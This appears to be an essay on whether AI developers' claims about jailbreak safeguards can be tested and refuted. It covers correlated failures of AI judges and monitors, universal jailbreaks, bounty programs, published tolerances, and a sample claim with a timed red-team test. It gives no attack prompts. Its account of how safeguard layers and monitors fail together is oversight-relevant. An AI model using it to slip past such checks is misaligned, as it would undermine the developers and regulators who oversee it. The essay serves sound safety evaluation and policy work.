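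Of the cases in the table, publication does the most damage, but only while the jailbreak works. Suppose attackers arrive at random times and each one's chances depend on whether a public jailbreak is available that day. If one is available one day in ten, the average total is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.042, which is within the tolerance. If one is available one day in five, the average is 0.054, which exceeds it. The claim fails once public jailbreaks are available more than one day in six. Anthropic forecast that they would be available one day in 5 to 10 or less, so with these invented figures the claim could be false even if the forecast is accurate.

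The Frontier Model Forum's draft jailbreak scale also accounts for whether a jailbreak has been published. According to Tom's Hardware, it scores likelihood, meaning how easily attackers can find and use a jailbreak, separately from the severity of what the jailbreak unlocks.

### Layers that fail together

The main argument for defense in depth, made in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is that several protections are better than one extremely dependable technique because no technique guarantees enough safety. If the layers are independent, their failure rates multiply (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), so three layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand.

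But independence is hard to get. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested programs that people had written independently to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard cases. The paper also cites research which found that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

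Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether systems that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out make the same mistakes. The test included 560 actions that the checkers should have blocked, such as deleting a production database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time.

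A layer of fixed rules that looks for dangerous patterns in the text missed 13.4% on its own, more than an AI judge did, but the two together missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their misses were independent. Yang also found that adding a set of cloud-computing rules cut the rule layer's own misses by 20% but caught nothing that got past any combination of three AI judges. So a better score for one layer doesn't show that the whole system has improved.

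Yang's test didn't involve jailbreaks or attackers who adapt to the checks. A person who knows the rules could write an action that no rule matches, and a jailbreaker looks for prompts that beat every layer. Safeguard failures could therefore be more closely linked under attack than they were in Yang's test. Even the combination of rules and a judge was only about halfway to independence on a separate set of cases that every layer mostly missed.

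If jailbreaks became too common, Anthropic might add pattern-based filters and classifiers that read a model's internals, according to its 2025 safeguards report. Yang's results support adding a different type of safeguard, as OpenAI did with its activation classifiers, rather than another AI judge.

Some of OpenAI's other safeguards depend on one another by design. The slower reasoning model checks only the conversations that a fast classifier passes on to it. This saves computing power and reduces false alarms, but the reasoning model can't catch a dangerous conversation that every fast classifier misses.

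Account reviews partly depend on the same monitors. OpenAI says that flagged activity can trigger a review of a user's account, and that it judges the account on a variety of signals. A jailbreak that keeps the monitors from flagging anything would remove some of those signals as well as the real-time block. The 0.9 in the table represents this effect. OpenAI doesn't say how often it would catch such a user by other means.

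Reports from bounty hunters and firms that watch forums don't depend on the classifiers, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason. These reports help with public jailbreaks, but a criminal who keeps a jailbreak private may go on using it for months. According to AI Frontiers, Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

### Can outsiders check?

To check a claim like the one in the table, outsiders would need to know how often attackers obtain a working jailbreak, how often and how quickly the developer catches them, and how often the layers fail together. Developers publish little of this. OpenAI's 80.6% detection rate for dangerous cyber cases is useful because it covers the fast classifiers and the reasoning model together. But it excludes the model's own refusals and comes from a fixed test set, so it doesn't measure how often one jailbreak gets past both the refusals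 and the detection system.

OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal report, which its leaders used to decide that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI withheld details that could help attackers. Anthropic also redacted the public version of its 2025 report and keeps the details of its threat models internal. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold the wording of a classifier's rules or a list of its weak points. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the average time before a ban or the share of test attacks that beat every layer, since an attacker could not learn what to type from either.

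Outside tests can provide some of the missing figures. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, compared with over 90% for the best systems. The 94.3% from OpenAI's own test doesn't contradict this, because the prompts differ and SecureBio may count some requests as high-risk that OpenAI permits. But a risk calculation using 94.3% would give a very different answer from one using 66%.

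This makes access for government testers more important, but that access may be shrinking. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites reports that UK AISI won't get to test new models from either company. According to Kelly, Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month.

### Tolerances set before and after a finding

Suppose testers find 12 universal jailbreaks in a month, and the developer then announces that it considers up to 15 acceptable. The announcement gives us no reason to trust the safeguards, because a developer with terrible safeguards could also have picked a limit above its own count. If the developer had announced the limit of 15 before testing began, staying below it would be some evidence that the safeguards were as good as the developer thought.

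Anthropic's forecast of one day in 5 to 10 is a useful tolerance because Anthropic published it in May 2025, before the jailbreaks it would apply to. Anthropic also said that if its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests as a result, it would consider this similar to a period with a universal jailbreak available, but worse. It expected such outages to be rare. Anthropic could argue that the eleven months without biological classifiers on its contractors' platforms don't meet this condition, since it found no clearly concerning misuse. But because it had stated the condition, critics can ask whether the model answered any harmful requests during those months.

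OpenAI's statement that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model is much harder to use against the company. OpenAI published it in the same card as UK AISI's findings, after the testers had reported them. The statement also gives no number, so it would be true whether there were five universal jailbreaks or five hundred.

A tolerance set late can still be fair. A developer may not have thought about some kind of jailbreak before, and it can still derive a reasonable limit from evidence unrelated to the new finding, such as how long a weapons project takes. But a calculation like the one by Clymer and colleagues depends heavily on expert guesses about attackers, and small changes to those guesses can bring an estimate back below the threshold. In the table, a developer could reduce the 0.09 for a jailbreak that fools the monitor to 0.045 by deciding that only a quarter of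 attackers, rather than half, could turn the output into harm. Outsiders could spot that change only if the developer had published its original figure.

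## What could developers state in advance that would count as refutation?

Before releasing a model, a developer could announce which findings would show that its safeguards are inadequate, to avoid the suspicion that it adjusted its figures afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written down parts of such a commitment, but neither company's main safety policy names a jailbreak finding that would lead the company to declare its safeguards inadequate.

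### What developers have already committed to

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers start by turning their policies into written requirements. A rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. Developers should also state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them. They should then list their safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

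The institute recommends reassessing safeguards after release because new jailbreaks can make them inadequate, but in its summary it doesn't specify which result would mean that a requirement is no longer met. Read literally, its sample requirement would fail the first time anyone used the model for a cyberattack, a standard no developer claims to meet. With a looser reading, a developer could see a new universal jailbreak every month and conclude each time that its safeguards still suffice. The example safety case that the AI Security Institute later presented is better because it includes a risk threshold and a deadline for fixing jailbreaks.

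In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic comes closest to setting a minimum standard when it promises to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026). A critic could show that this promise is false, but the evidence needed depends on which classifiers Anthropic means. If it means the generation it released in 2025, the standard would be about one high-risk jailbreak per 53,000 queries, since bounty hunters found 13 in about 695,000. Anthropic would then have broken its promise if equally skilled people needed only 20,000 queries per jailbreak against a new system. If it means the stricter prototype from its first bounty, the standard would be higher.

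Anthropic also doesn't say what it would do if its classifiers fell below this standard. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report that must disclose noteworthy changes to its protections. Between reports, it may have to publish an extra analysis because of a much more capable model, but not because of a jailbreak. The promise also wouldn't have covered Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, because none of the policy's four capability thresholds is about help with hacking.

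Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) stated a clearer consequence than its current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. It now commits to delays only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong protections of their own. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing.

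OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to stating a test. OpenAI says that for each safeguard it chooses a measure of effectiveness and a threshold to meet. The framework suggests measures such as how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, the results of public bounties, and the time taken to patch a known jailbreak, but it gives no threshold for any of them. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the standard for High-capability models "super vague".

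If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to "validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards". So a jailbreak can trigger a review, but OpenAI doesn't say which result would make it withdraw a model. For each route to harm, it is also enough for OpenAI to argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Even if a universal jailbreak refuted the first argument, OpenAI could still rely on its monitors.

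Developers can publish a testable goal and a deadline, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty hunters combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared the system with the bounties it had run between April and September, and completed the goal in October. Outsiders would have noticed if it had missed the deadline. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it describes such goals as "not hard commitments", so failing would have had no set consequence.

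### What the law adds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A critic would need to know those conditions to tell whether a jailbreak refutes the justification, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them.

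For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also says it will reassess the risks and update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe the basis for accepting those risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, riskier uses of the model, and a serious incident. It doesn't mention jailbreaks. But if OpenAI had accepted the risks because universal jailbreaks were hard to find, and testers then kept finding them within hours, it would be difficult to argue that this basis still held.

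In that case, OpenAI promises to publish an updated report, not to withdraw the model. It says it doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high unless it adds further safeguards, but it doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model it had already deployed for the same reason.

The two frameworks also define severe harm differently. OpenAI's legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its voluntary framework starts at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So if a jailbreak made an attack with 200 deaths likely, it would undermine OpenAI's legal justification but not its voluntary claim about severe harm.

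### A claim that could fail

The table shows a claim that Anthropic could have made about Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the launch. All the terms are invented.

| Element | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| System | Fable 5 with the classifiers running on 9 June 2026 |
| Forbidden requests | 50 hacking tasks, chosen and sealed before launch. A jailbreak counts if it gets the model to complete at least 10 |
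| Bypass cost | 2,000 hours on average for professional security researchers without inside information |
| Response | Anthropic blocks a jailbreak that counts within 7 days of hearing about it |
| Baseline | Models available to the public on 1 June 2026, none of which can complete any of the 50 tasks |
| Judge | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Consequence | If the cost or response claim fails, only vetted customers keep access until CAISI confirms a fix, and Anthropic publishes a corrected estimate |

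If a developer names the version its claim covers, it can't answer a finding about that version with a claim about another. UK AISI took six hours to break a version of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. If OpenAI had named the version, the finding could have refuted a claim about the old safeguards, and OpenAI would have needed a new test before making the same claim about the new ones.

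Developers already use dated baselines when they decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI compares a model's help for novices with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic defines one of its weapons thresholds relative to the best AI models of 2023. But in its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already deployed across the industry, without naming those models. Listing the models and giving a date would have let others check this claim. A fixed baseline would also prevent a jailbreak from looking harmless because of competitors' later releases, as can happen on Anthropic's severity scale.

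The cost claim needs a rule for deciding when it has failed, because an attacker may get lucky. We also can't count the hours of everyone who attacks a public model. So a report of a jailbreak that counts could start a fixed test, in which CAISI hires professional researchers who haven't seen the jailbreak to attack the same system for 100 hours in total. If the true average is 2,000 hours and search times are exponentially distributed, the chance that they find a jailbreak that counts is

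1 − e^(−100/2000) ≈ 4.9%

A developer could claim that finding a jailbreak takes about 2,000 hours on average, and agree that the claim fails if testers find one within 100 hours. A true claim would then fail about one time in 20. The test would expose the claim 96% of the time if the true average is 30 hours, but only 39% of the time if it is 200 hours. A 700-hour test in which two finds count as failure would also fail a true claim about one time in 20, and would expose a 200-hour average 86% of the time. At the $520 an hour that Anthropic calculated for a successful bounty hunter, the short test would cost $52,000 and the long one $364,000.

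Anthropic's policy already has rules that would suit an outside judge. For external reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic chooses people with no financial interest in the company and lets them publish their criticism. But it has to get an external review only if a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and it has also removed important information from the public report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one.

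A judge also needs access to the safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to let government partners test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, and to share the new safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks. CAISI is part of the department that restricted Fable 5, so a company might reasonably prefer UK AISI. Either would do if both sides accept the judge before a dispute arises.

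### Amazon's jailbreak under these terms

In Anthropic's tests, weaker models produced the same output that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so under these terms that output wouldn't have counted against Fable 5. That result wouldn't have cleared the model, though, because CAISI would then have tried Amazon's technique on the 50 sealed tasks.

If Fable 5 had completed fewer than 10 of them, the claim would have survived, and Anthropic could have pointed to terms it published before launch. Anthropic presumably thinks Fable 5 would have fallen short of 10, since it says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The technique would still have been worth blocking, but the terms would have given nobody grounds to restrict the model.

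If Fable 5 had completed 10 or more, Anthropic would have had seven days to block the technique, and CAISI's researchers would have started their 100 hours. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the government's order, so it might have missed the deadline, although it spent part of that time reviewing the report with the government. If it had missed the deadline, only vetted customers would have been able to use Fable 5. That is milder than what happened in June, when every customer lost access before anyone had published a test of how broadly the technique worked.

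These terms would have settled only the argument about the jailbreak. The government was also worried about which foreign companies should have access to Mythos 5, which the terms don't cover. And officials could have refused to be bound by terms that Anthropic wrote alone.

### Would published limits help attackers?

Publishing some of these statements might help attackers. If a developer promises to ban attackers within three days, they know to finish sooner. If it admits that an expert needs only seven hours to bypass its safeguards, more people may think it worth trying.

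The sealed tasks are the most sensitive part because they show attackers what the developer is most worried about. The developer could give them to the judge and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the tasks' text, so that any later change to the text could be detected. The AI Security Institute accepts that a developer needn't share every sensitive detail with everyone involved, and suggests publishing a redacted version of the justification. Under its current policy, Anthropic discloses that it has removed something from a public report even when it can't reveal what it removed.

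The developer should still publish how much effort a bypass takes and how long it allows itself for a fix. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a finding contradicts the claim. If a bypass takes little effort, keeping that secret also protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public, since skilled attackers will soon discover how easy the system is to break.

### Would strict triggers stop people from looking?

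If one report could force a company to withdraw its best-selling model, the company would have good reason to run fewer bounties, define jailbreaks narrowly and reject borderline reports. It might also make testers sign stricter confidentiality agreements. Rivals would have a reason to look for jailbreaks at the most damaging moment, and a criminal who found one could demand money for staying quiet.

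This is a serious objection to any rule that counts reports. Under the terms in the table, a report only triggers a test and starts a deadline, so a company that receives 30 reports and fixes them all in time has met its response claim. The terms would also need to require the judge to run its test at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, so that a company gains nothing by discouraging reports.

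A company that fears the 100-hour test will still prefer not to hear about jailbreaks that might trigger an extra one. Regular tests by the judge reduce the benefit of not knowing, but the company could make those tests harder by limiting the judge's access to its system.

### Would releases stop?

Anthropic argued in June that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak as a reason to recall a model, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic is right about that standard, since UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

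But a trigger doesn't have to be that strict. FAR.AI broke two leading models for under $300 each and failed to break two others, so requiring a bypass to cost at least, say, $5,000 would have stopped some releases and allowed others. The consequence can also be smaller than a recall. The claim would still be refutable if the developer promised only to announce that it was false and publish a new estimate if the trigger is met.

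Anthropic says in its policy that if one company pauses to improve its protections while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a reasonable argument against promising to pause alone, and a good reason to want the same conditions for pausing at every company, by law if necessary. It's a much weaker reason for a company not to state what would prove its claims wrong, because competitors gain little when a company honestly corrects a claim.

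According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei has since called for government agencies or licensed organizations to test models, and for regulators to have the power to block releases whose risks they find unacceptable. Regulators would have to decide what counts as unacceptable, and companies would want to know that standard before spending money on a launch.

Developers already accept some delays. OpenAI says it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company was acting on a published trigger, and Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. The companies chose the standard and the length of the delay themselves, so outsiders can't tell whether they would also stop after an unfavorable test result.
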